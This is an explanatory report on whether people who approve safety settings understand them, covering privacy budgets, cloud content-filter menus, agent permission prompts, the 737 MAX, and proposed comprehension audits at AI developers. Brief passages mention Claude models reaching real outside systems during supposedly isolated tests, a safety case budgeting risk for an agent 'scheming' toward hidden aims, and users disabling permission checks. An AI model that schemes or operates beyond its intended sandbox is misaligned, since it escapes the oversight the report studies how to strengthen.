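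Good defaults can hide such confusion. In a usability test of an earlier tool, *PSI (Ψ)* (2016), 27 of 28 users set ε within the range the documentation advised, and the other confused ε with another parameter. The 27 may have understood ε or just followed the documentation.

Reading the results may be harder than choosing the setting. In *Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (2024), people who divided a privacy budget between statistics got more than half of the benefit they could have gained by dividing it well. They seem to have lost more by failing to extract and report the information in the results than by dividing the budget badly.

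Organisations have sometimes chosen ε without much analysis. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) describes interviews by Dwork and colleagues in which some practitioners admitted their choice was arbitrary. A group at the US Census Bureau picked a value that made its statistics accurate enough, then tripled it so that researchers could publish more without going back to a committee. Tripling ε cubes the permitted factor, so if the first value had been 1, the factor would have gone from 2.7 to 20.

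Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, propose the reverse, in which the person in charge first decides what odds of an outsider learning something sensitive are tolerable and then converts those odds into ε. Executives are better placed to judge tolerable odds than to choose ε directly. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that the real difficulty is estimating privacy risk in a particular context, which any rigorous method has to face. That seems right, but ε should still be explained. The "82 out of 100" in the workplace scenario assumes a manager who knows everyone else's answer, and an approver should know that as well as the number.

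### Panels that set pass marks

*Standard Setting Panelist Cognition* (Katz, 2019) describes a long-established procedure that examination boards use to choose thresholds. A panel of experts first agrees on what a barely qualified candidate can do. In the common Angoff method, each member then estimates the probability that such a candidate would answer each question correctly. The probabilities are added up to give a pass mark, so an average probability of 0.65 on a 100-question exam gives a pass mark of 65. Members may then see how hard each question was in practice and how many candidates would pass, discuss the figures, and revise their estimates.

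Panelists usually fill in surveys after the training and at the end, reporting whether the training was adequate, what influenced their judgments, and whether they agree with the recommended mark. These surveys don't test their understanding. Baron, Sireci and Slater (2020), in *Evaluating Panelists' Understanding of Standard Setting Data*, looked more closely at eight panels of teachers. Many understood the data they received, but others didn't, and some read too much into the statistics on the panel's own judgments.

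Katz also describes a study in which McGinty took notes on panel discussions and found that members were particularly confused about which decisions were matters of policy. They had to estimate how a borderline candidate *would* do, but it's easy to start describing how a successful candidate *should* do instead. An approver could likewise confuse how many harmful requests a filter will miss with how many misses the company should tolerate.

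The most revealing experiments are the two in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* (Clauser, Mee and Baldwin, 2009), in which experts set a standard for a medical licensing exam. The experts saw accurate figures on candidates' performance for some questions and manipulated figures for others, and they revised their estimates substantially in both cases. Trusting official data is reasonable, and the experts presumably had no reason to suspect manipulation. But if approvers also move towards whatever figures they are given, showing them the consequences of a threshold gives little protection when those figures are wrong. Putting a deliberate error in a comprehension check would test for this directly.

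Experts may find the underlying judgment difficult even with honest data. *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments* (Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues, 2017) examined the Bookmark method, in which panellists go through questions in order of difficulty and mark the point where a borderline candidate would start to fail. The pass marks shifted with the difficulty of the questions in the booklet, although the standard was meant to stay the same.

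### When a clearer figure doesn't change the decision

People may not notice when one format helps them understand more than another. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody could work out what a positive result meant from percentages, while almost 30% could from counts. Yet the two groups gave the information similar ratings for usefulness. A company that chooses a briefing by asking approvers which one they prefer could therefore end up with the worse one.

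Correcting a probability estimate may also leave the decision unchanged. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, 73% of practitioners would give antibiotics for suspected pneumonia after a clear X-ray. Some might do so even if they knew the chance of pneumonia was only 10–19%, because untreated pneumonia can be worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics. Overestimation does seem to directly explain why 78% would treat for reduced blood flow to the heart after a positive stress test, since their median estimate of the chance of disease was 70% and the real chance was 2–11%. The survey didn't give practitioners the correct probabilities and ask again, so it can't show how many would have changed their decisions.

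The mismatch between choices and understanding was clearer in the workplace experiment, where the sample reports produced the worst understanding and the greatest willingness to answer honestly. Compared with the description that left out ε, the odds of sharing were nearly four times as high with the sample reports and about twice as high with the two odds formats. A company that judged its explanations by how many people agreed would have picked the one people understood least. *Models Matter* (2024), a later study of privacy explanations, likewise warns that the most persuasive explanation isn't necessarily the best.

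Participants were less willing to share when the protection was weaker, and each increase of 1 in ε reduced the odds of sharing by about 19%. For someone approving a threshold, counts and trees are the best-supported way to show how often an alarm is right, and stated odds are a good way to show what an abstract setting means for one person. A company still has to ask approvers separately what would happen at a different value, because these experiments mostly tested people on the numbers they were shown.

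## Evidence from systems in use and from an accident investigation

Many approvers work for companies that build products on another company's AI model. They use a menu with options such as "low", "medium" and "high" to choose how strictly to filter harmful content, and never see a formula or an error rate. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all offer menus like this, but "high" doesn't mean the same thing in all three.

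### What "high" means

Google's *Safety settings* explains the options in the Gemini API, the service through which other companies use Google's Gemini models. The filter rates how likely content is to be unsafe, and the customer chooses the lowest rating to block. The "block_only_high" option, which Google's menu calls "Block few", therefore blocks only content rated very likely to be unsafe. The ratings don't measure how bad the content is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second sentence worse.

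Microsoft's Azure service rates content by severity. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the strictest option blocks content of low, medium and high severity, and the most lenient of the three standard options blocks only high-severity content. By default, Azure blocks medium- and high-severity content.

In Amazon Bedrock, the equivalent service from AWS, the customer chooses the filter's strength. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a high-strength filter blocks anything the classifier considers harmful, even with low confidence, while a low-strength filter blocks only what it considers harmful with high confidence. An engineer who says "we block at low" could mean low confidence, while the approver thinks they mean low strength.

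| Service | What the level refers to | What "high" blocks | Compared with "low", "high" blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Probability that content is unsafe | Only content very likely to be unsafe | Less |
| Azure | Severity of the content | Only the most severe content | Less |
| Bedrock | Strength of the filter | Content rated harmful with any confidence from low upwards | More |

Suppose a customer types a mildly prejudiced joke into a shop's chatbot. To keep things simple, assume that all three services would agree about the joke: there is a medium probability that it counts as hateful, and its severity is low. (Real classifiers wouldn't agree so neatly.)

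| Level chosen for hateful content | Gemini API | Azure | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Medium | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Low | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

No filter level gives the same result for the joke on all three services. If the shop moved its chatbot from Bedrock to Azure and kept the filter on "high", the joke would go from blocked to allowed. An approver who had been told only that the level was unchanged would have no reason to expect this.

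The result also depends on the content. A remark that is probably innocent but would be a grave threat if the customer meant it has a low probability and a high severity. At "high", the Gemini API allows such a remark, while Azure and Bedrock block it.

Even one company's options can differ from product to product. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a setting that is also called BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, but by default Google Cloud's programming interface blocks content if either the probability or the severity is high. It would therefore block the threatening remark, which the Gemini API allows. The "Block few" option on Google Cloud's website uses probability alone, so it would allow the remark. The same documentation says in one place that BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH will block "most of the content" classified as dangerous, and in another that it blocks less than any other option. Both can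 be true if most dangerous content gets a high rating, but someone who reads only the first statement could easily think they had chosen a strict filter.

Keeping the default setting is no safer than guessing, because defaults differ between providers. Google turns its adjustable filters off by default for recent Gemini models and relies on the models' training to avoid most harmful answers, whereas Azure's filter is on by default.

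### When the manual is backwards

As of June 2026, Microsoft's newer overview of its guardrails described the "Low" threshold as flagging content of low severity and above, and the "High" threshold as flagging only the most severe content, which matches the older table. But it also labeled "Low" the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive. This is backwards, because a filter that flags more content is more restrictive. Microsoft's guide to severity levels labeled them the same way.

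This could lead a careful customer to make a bad decision. In its instructions for setting up guardrails, Microsoft sensibly recommended starting with a restrictive filter and relaxing it later, but told customers to do this by starting with "higher severity thresholds" and adjusting downward. If the thresholds work as the tables describe, a company that followed this advice would launch with its weakest filter while believing it was being cautious.

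The labels may come from a menu whose levels refer to the amount of blocking. Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* tells students to raise the threshold to the "Highest blocking level". In the invented misuse filter, however, raising the threshold reduces blocking.

One customer ran into this contradiction in September 2025. In *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, Kumar (2025) described spending four hours with Azure's support staff because the filter was blocking content for no apparent reason. Support recommended "high", which would let more through according to the manual, but the menu implied the opposite. Kumar tried "high", found that it blocked even more, and went back to "low". Reading the manual more carefully wouldn't have helped, and a quiz based on it would have marked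 the right answer wrong, but sending a few sample requests through the filter showed what the setting did.

An approver can also know a filter's level without knowing where it applies. On Azure, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model it runs on. In Microsoft's example, a model has a violence filter on its inputs and outputs, and an agent using that model has a different filter level. Azure applies only the agent's level, and it doesn't scan the agent's tool calls (the requests it sends to other software) for violence unless someone has set up filtering for them. A person who approved the model's filter could describe it accurately and still not know that it had no effect on the agent.

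The menus and manuals leave plenty of room for misunderstanding, but they don't show how often approvers choose the wrong level. Kumar is one customer, and many others presumably test their filters before launch. Still, users complain when a filter blocks too much, so that mistake is easier to discover than choosing a filter that is too weak. Few of the people who benefit from a weak filter are likely to report it.

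### Yes or no

Permission prompts offer a simpler choice than a menu, and researchers have studied them for longer. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. At the time, Android phones listed what an app would be able to use, such as the internet or the owner's contacts, before installing it, and people had to accept the whole list or do without the app. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the list. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, so roughly four in five of those who paid attention must have got at least one wrong.

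Android has since changed how it asks, so these percentages apply only to the older prompts. But they show that failing to look at a prompt and failing to understand it are separate problems, which a company could easily confuse. Making people look would not have been enough, because most of those who looked still misunderstood something.

Coding agents now ask for permission far more often than phones did, and the requests are harder to read. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use these agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A careful code review can miss an action such as deleting a file, which may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions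 without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but knowing about the danger evidently didn't make people careful.

The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the 61% may not apply to developers in general. Anthropic's figures come from actual use of Claude Code, but they also need some caution because the company published them to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Plans are easier to read than commands, and users see fewer of them. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they understand plans better. Approving a release threshold is more like approving a plan than a command, which is mildly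 encouraging.

### What a 97% approval rate can hide

A user who approves 97% of requests may trust the agent for good reason, may be tired of answering, or may not understand the requests. Suppose an agent sends each of three developers 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and each developer approves 970.

| Developer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
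| Trusts the agent, but recognises the dangerous commands | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Is tired, and refuses 30 at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% |
| Reads everything, but refuses whatever looks complicated | 0, if the harmful commands look simple | 30 | 97% |

The first developer catches every harmful request and the third catches none, yet they would look identical in a log of approvals. Even a perfect reviewer could approve 99% of these requests, so the company can't fault a reviewer for a high approval rate without knowing which requests were harmful.

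Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provided that information, along with some idea of why most of them approved the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They can't have forgotten what the commands meant that quickly, so fatigue or habit most likely caused the decline. However, people who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

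Fatigue during the session doesn't explain why testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands near the beginning. Some may not have understood the commands. Others may already have been in the habit of clicking "yes", or have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong in a test environment that didn't contain their own work. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have needed to stop some testers and ask what the command would do. A tester who answered correctly but had approved the command anyway would need a different remedy from one who didn't know.

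Some prompts don't contain enough information for anyone to answer that question. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py. An experienced programmer could understand every word of the prompt and still not know what they were approving. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", which avoids hundreds of prompts in a session. Because the reports are all of problems, they can't show how often automatic approval causes none.

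People also write standing rules for their agents, which are closer to safety settings because one decision covers every later case. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow anything run through Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command. A user who writes such a rule may think they have approved only one programming language, when they have removed nearly all the protection. Permission checks were off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions.

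*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Policies that people wrote themselves in advance blocked fewer of the actions that went too far than either individual approval or an automated reviewer did. People had also explicitly approved most of these actions when the agent asked.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners mostly understood agents through what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what happened to their data or how the agent made decisions. The researchers recommend that software not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. If an agent infers from 200 approvals by a tired user that the user is happy to have files deleted, it will stop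 asking, and the user will have changed a safety setting without realising it.

On the other hand, fewer checks can go together with closer attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users allow more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. They may have learned where their attention is useful. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that someone who understands nothing can satisfy a system that requires only approval or rejection, but that a one-word approval can also follow real deliberation. Similarly, an executive who has approved 40 thresholds and refused none could be showing the affirmation bias found in the experiments on written rules, or could have a good engineering team that proposed sound thresholds.

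### The limit on the Boeing 737 MAX

All these people saw the real request or menu, but some of those who approved the Boeing 737 MAX did not know what its final design did. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS wasn't an AI system, but Boeing had to choose how far the software could move the stabiliser each time, much as an AI developer has to choose how much a system can do before a person steps in.

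Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, the limit described in the safety assessment. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, because air flows over the tail more slowly. The final design still allowed much less movement at high speed, but the change also let MCAS act in ordinary low-speed flight, including soon after take-off.

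Some of the people who needed to know about the change did not hear of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not updated documents submitted for certification to reflect how MCAS had changed. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation (2020) reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers and the staff responsible for approving the level of pilot training told investigators that they did not.

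The FAA group that decided on pilot training had also been misled about when MCAS could operate. It believed that the system worked only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre. In a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. According to the agreement, the pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS also worked at low speeds, but didn't correct the group. The group left MCAS out of its July 2017 report on training, and airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022, and Boeing's admission doesn't establish his personal guilt.

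If someone had tested one of those certification engineers in 2017, the engineer would have said that MCAS could move the stabiliser 0.6 degrees. They might also have said that it would do nothing at low speed after a sensor failure, and explained why. Both answers would have been correct for the system as originally assessed. An examiner working from the same documents would have given full marks, and harder questions wouldn't have exposed the problem.

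That engineer's problem was mainly not knowing that the limit had changed, rather than not understanding it. A better explanation can help an approver who misunderstands a setting, but when nobody has told the approver about a revision, the company has to fix how it passes on changes and then check again that the approver understands the new number. The same problem could arise with the misuse filter if engineers retrain the software that gives requests their suspicion scores without telling the approver. The cut-off would stay the same, but it might let through twice as many harmful requests as the approver expected.

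People who knew the new limit also had misunderstandings. Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019) found that Boeing had made incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction and had not fully reviewed the combined effects in the cockpit. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests had pushed the nose down without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause this. On the real flights, that failure also set off other warnings, which divided the pilots' attention.

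The 2.5-degree limit was easy to misread because it applied to each activation, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots had countered it. Someone could know the exact limit and wrongly assume that it capped the total movement. A good prediction question would have been "What happens if the sensor stays wrong and the pilots correct the movement only partly each time?"

Boeing had some of the relevant knowledge long before the crashes. A US House of Representatives committee (2020) described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to do certification work for the FAA knew about this finding, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

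Investigators examined this revision closely because two aircraft had crashed, so the case can't show how often approvers miss a change. AI developers may be better or worse than Boeing was at telling approvers about changes. Aircraft certification benefits from decades of established procedure, whereas an AI company may revise a filter several times a month.

### A simulation connected to the internet

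An approver can also be wrong when nobody has decided to change anything. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to take place in a simulation, and the models had been told that they would. But a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, as Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

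The intended setting, which cut the environment off from the outside world, was about as easy to understand as a safety setting can be. A person responsible for the tests could have correctly explained what it meant, why it mattered, and what might happen if somebody removed the barrier. But a different setting was running, and those answers would have been wrong about it.

At Boeing, an approver could in principle have learned the real limit by asking the flight-test staff. Asking a colleague helps less with a misconfiguration, because the colleague may have read the same plan and believe the same thing. The dependable way to find out is to test the environment, for example by trying to load a harmless website from inside it before the model starts work. If the page loads, the environment isn't isolated, even if the configuration file lists it as isolated. An approver doesn't have to run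 the test personally but should know who ran it and whether anyone has changed the environment since.

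## Procedures proposed for AI developers

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say they know of no published safety regime for advanced AI that requires the people responsible for work to show that they understand it before it goes ahead. They propose having independent auditors question the people who built part of an AI system, and delaying any release that depends on that part if nobody can explain it. Barrett and colleagues propose that anyone deciding whether to deploy a system first write down what they do and don't understand about it, then take tests. Neither procedure has a track record in a real company yet.

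### A minimum level of understanding

Both proposals need some idea of how much understanding is enough. In *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) call this minimum the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. A person below it can still press "approve" but can't provide real oversight. The threshold depends on the person's role.

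Lin and colleagues define the minimum as three abilities: checking an output instead of accepting it because it sounds plausible, rebuilding the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognising when to stop and call for help. For the misuse filter, checking would mean noticing that a proposal describes the higher cut-off as "stricter" while its figures show missed requests tripling. Rebuilding the reasoning would mean working out, without a summary, why fewer than one alarm in 100 is right. Recognising when to stop would mean realising that error rates measured on ordinary traffic may not hold during an organised attack.

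Strength in one capacity can't make up for weakness in another. An approver who scored 30 on recognising limits and 90 on each of the other two capacities would average 70, which might look acceptable. This approver could calculate the filter's error rates correctly and still use them long after they stopped applying.

Lin and colleagues want organisations to repeat the checks periodically, without AI help, because they expect understanding to fade as AI does more of the reasoning. They also expect oversight to fail suddenly, since everything seems fine until something unusual happens. Shen and Tamkin's quiz results are consistent with the idea that delegating work reduces understanding, but they don't show whether oversight would fail suddenly. Lin and colleagues don't give a pass mark for any job, so a company would have to choose its own.

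If someone who approves safety settings does not understand them well enough, the proposed procedures call for the organisation to redesign the work so that the person does more of the reasoning, narrow the role (for example, by adding a second reviewer), or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. The stated reason is that the person would otherwise be there mainly to take the blame.

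### Writing down what one understands

In Barrett and colleagues' procedure, experts first write an account of why the system is safe, how good the evidence is, and which simplifications the argument relies on. The decision maker reads and questions this account, then writes a *Personal Understanding Statement* claiming to understand enough to make one particular decision. The statement has to cover four objects.

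| Object | What it includes | Example for the misuse filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety justification | The claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough | Why the company thinks it can tolerate 30 missed requests a day |
| System in context | The system, its surroundings and its controls | What happens to a request after the filter flags it |
| Decision | What the decision is for, and what follows if it is wrong | Who could be hurt, and how quickly the company could restore the old cut-off |
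| Choice of decision | Why the company is considering this decision and not another | Why it wants to move the cut-off instead of retraining the filter |

A weakness in the last row can undermine the other three. An approver who understands the filter, the argument and the consequences could still make the wrong decision if they don't know that retraining would reduce false alarms without letting more harm through.

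The decision maker must show five abilities for each object. Barrett and colleagues drafted 33 tests of these abilities for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people. RobotCorp is considering letting a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 model write software for its products.

- **Reason:** with the safety case closed, reconstruct the ways in which bad code could hurt someone.
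- **Explain:** write a page for a production-line worker, who must then be able to answer basic questions about it.
- **Predict:** say what would follow from six changes that an expert has prepared in secret, such as halving the overseers' capacity. At least five answers must be right or well reasoned.
- **Challenge:** find the two or three errors that an expert has planted in an analysis, without knowing how many there are.
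- **Revise:** say what evidence would reverse the recommendation.

Planted errors like these would have exposed the exam panellists who adjusted their estimates to manipulated data. The planted errors and the secret changes are both good tests because somebody fixes the answers beforehand. Other tests are weaker. In three of the prediction tests, the decision maker marks their own answers, which brings back the problem with self-ratings. The project group marks several others by consensus, and in a real company that group might include people who want the approval.

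To make the "revise" answers easier to check, Lumbroso suggests recording each important choice with the condition under which it would have gone the other way. An approver might write, "I would reject this cut-off if it let through more than 40 harmful requests a day." They could have made the condition up to satisfy the form, but a colleague can later check whether they act on it when the figure reaches 45.

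### Following one gap through

The statement also includes a register of what the decision maker doesn't understand. For each item, they record how well they understand it (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If the decision does depend on it, they must learn it, rely on somebody else and state why, or not make the decision. Otherwise, they only need to record the gap.

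One RobotCorp entry concerns the safety case's main claim, that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products. The person playing the decision maker wrote that they understood "not at all" how the 1 in 10,000 figure was derived, and that the decision depended on it.

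More reading wouldn't have filled this gap. In its list of weaknesses in the safety case, the team notes that nobody had derived the figure, so there was no expert to rely on either. Someone had to work out a defensible figure, or the decision maker had to decline. In the trial, the entry repeated all three options from the form, so it doesn't show which one a real decision maker would have chosen.

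Trying to derive the figure would have turned up another problem. The safety case divides the permitted risk among possible causes: 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues aims of its own. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or through the company's own systems, such as its finances. The draft allows the full 1 in 40,000 for the robots' code alone, and

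1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

so there is nothing left for harm through the company's systems. Barrett and colleagues do say that they hadn't settled this last division, and the case was only a draft. But a decision maker who accepted "1 in 10,000" without adding up the parts would have no way of noticing.

Whether a gap in understanding matters also depends on the decision. RobotCorp's team couldn't make a convincing case for deploying the agent, so they changed the question to whether the company should pay for more controls and evidence. One register entry concerns faulty code in robots that customers already have, which would remain even if the company suspended the agent. The decision maker only partly understood whether a recall would work, and judged that this gap didn't matter for funding but would for deployment. If the company reused the funding statement for deployment,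 it would carry over a gap that had become serious.

### Relying on other people

No chief executive can check every experiment in a risk report, so Barrett and colleagues allow *warranted deference*, relying on another person's understanding for stated and defensible reasons. The decision maker still has to understand what role the part they take on trust plays in the argument. Writing "I trust the safety team" wouldn't be enough. For the misuse filter, an approver could write, "I can't repeat the test that found a 1% false-alarm rate, but an outside team has repeated it, and I know that a rate of 2% would roughly double the alarms."

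Deference can also form a chain. A chief executive may rely on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the executive could show that this is justified. If each of the three links passed on an accurate picture 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, the executive would get an accurate picture about 73% of the time:

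0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The executive can shorten the chain by questioning the engineers directly. In one of the drafted tests, a decision maker who accepted a risk on the technical team's word learns that the team didn't adequately understand it either, and has to say how this affects the decision.

### The two trials

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy spent 12 weeks on the RobotCorp scenario, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. Each wrote about one of the four objects, so nobody produced a complete statement. The part about the decision itself lacked its main claim. The part about the choice of decision listed no gaps in understanding, which could mean the writer had none or hadn't noticed them.

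Writing the statements made team members admit to gaps in a safety case they had helped build. One wrote that a good argument can make people feel they understand it before they do. This fits the experiments on explaining devices, though the sample was only four people, who may have favored the method because it was their own.

The work also revealed a risk for companies that buy AI from others. RobotCorp's team hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's published argument that its model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. But the argument assumed Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues also took "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. An approver at RobotCorp could have quoted Google DeepMind's conclusion accurately and still been wrong about what it meant for the robots.

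The second scenario used the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a treaty against building superintelligent AI. The team sketched the argument and the decision facing heads of government, but ran out of time before writing a Personal Understanding Statement.

Barrett and colleagues haven't yet tried the tests either, and they may take too long, since one of them takes 90 minutes. A full set might be reasonable before a major release, but it would be too much for a filter that engineers adjust several times a month. For small changes, a company could keep a few tests with fixed answers and drop the essays.

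### Auditing the people who built it

Bodkin and colleagues worry about an earlier stage, when researchers lose track of what AI has written for them. They report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Anthropic's figures for August 2026, Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's research and development work. Under Anthropic's definition, a human supervises that work and approves the results but doesn't have to understand them.

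Auditors with the skills of subject experts would work inside the company for months. They would choose contributions to audit, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. They would pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team producing much more code while its members comment on less of it. The auditors would prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, with too little notice for anyone to learn the work from scratch.

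At the meeting, team members can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They need to understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and know the results well. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field generally knows. The auditors then choose a grade.

| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | For every important question, at least one responsible person could answer | None, though auditors may recommend improvements |
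| Conditional pass | There was a gap in a less important part, or an expert had recently left | A manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | There was one critical gap, or a pattern of gaps in an important part | Releases that depend on the work pause, and an executive must fix the problem |
| Unable to assess | The meeting didn't take place in time | The same pause, until it does |

After a conditional pass or a failure, the auditors hold a follow-up to confirm that the team has closed the gap. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that people can't win an appeal by studying after the meeting. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

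Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two invented audits, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In the first, a team has built software that trains many versions of a model, scores them on accuracy, regression tests and safety, and automatically sends the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the software well but, when an auditor asks what happens to training runs that stop early, wrongly says that it excludes them. The code actually fills in any missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a version that crashed before its safety test could have received the median safety score and gone out to other teams. Nobody present knew whether that had happened. The team fails, although every routine measure of its work had looked healthy.

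In the second audit, an engineer saw a six-point swing on one benchmark, reran the test, and reported only the second result. The engineer can list possible causes and admits that the true one is unknown, but can't justify leaving out the first result. The team passes because the engineer understands what happened and the mistake was in scientific judgment. This standard seems fair to builders and rewards honesty, but it would be too lenient for the person approving the release, whose job is to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

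### How many audits a company would need

Auditors can't examine everything, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits would probably reveal a widespread problem. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail. One random audit passes with probability 1 − f, and n audits all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability P of finding at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

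and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure when the failure rate is 25%, the company needs at least ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) ≈ 16.008 audits, which rounds up to 17.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

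These numbers apply when the auditors choose contributions at random from the whole company. They would learn less by picking three teams and auditing several contributions from each, because a team that understands one piece of its work probably understands the others.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they noticed only 60% of failures, a true failure rate of 25% would appear to be 15%, and the company would need 29 audits instead of 17. Even if 16% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would all pass about 5% of the time. Seventeen passes are therefore good evidence that understanding has not collapsed across the company, but not that every team still understands its important systems.

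### What the falling comment rate measures

To show that human attention is already stretched, Bodkin and colleagues analysed code changes in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about four comments per 1,000 lines they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for changes with no detected use of AI, and to 36% for changes where AI use was detected.

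But people were also submitting far more code. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Multiplying the two changes gives

2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3

so the total number of comments could have risen by about 30% while the number per line fell by more than half. This is only a rough calculation, because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of code. Still, it suggests that reviewers may be working as hard as before and falling behind, rather than losing interest. The share of changes without detected AI use that got any human review also stayed at about 80%.

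Neither figure measures understanding. A reviewer can read a change carefully and leave no comments, or leave three that only correct spelling. The line count includes automatically generated files, which nobody would normally comment on. The repositories are also public, so they may not resemble the leading developers' private code. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as a reason to look more closely at a team, and the figures justify little more than that.

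### Cost, delay and rehearsed answers

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a trial of 22 audits over three months. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time needed to set up access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, which a large AI developer could easily manage.

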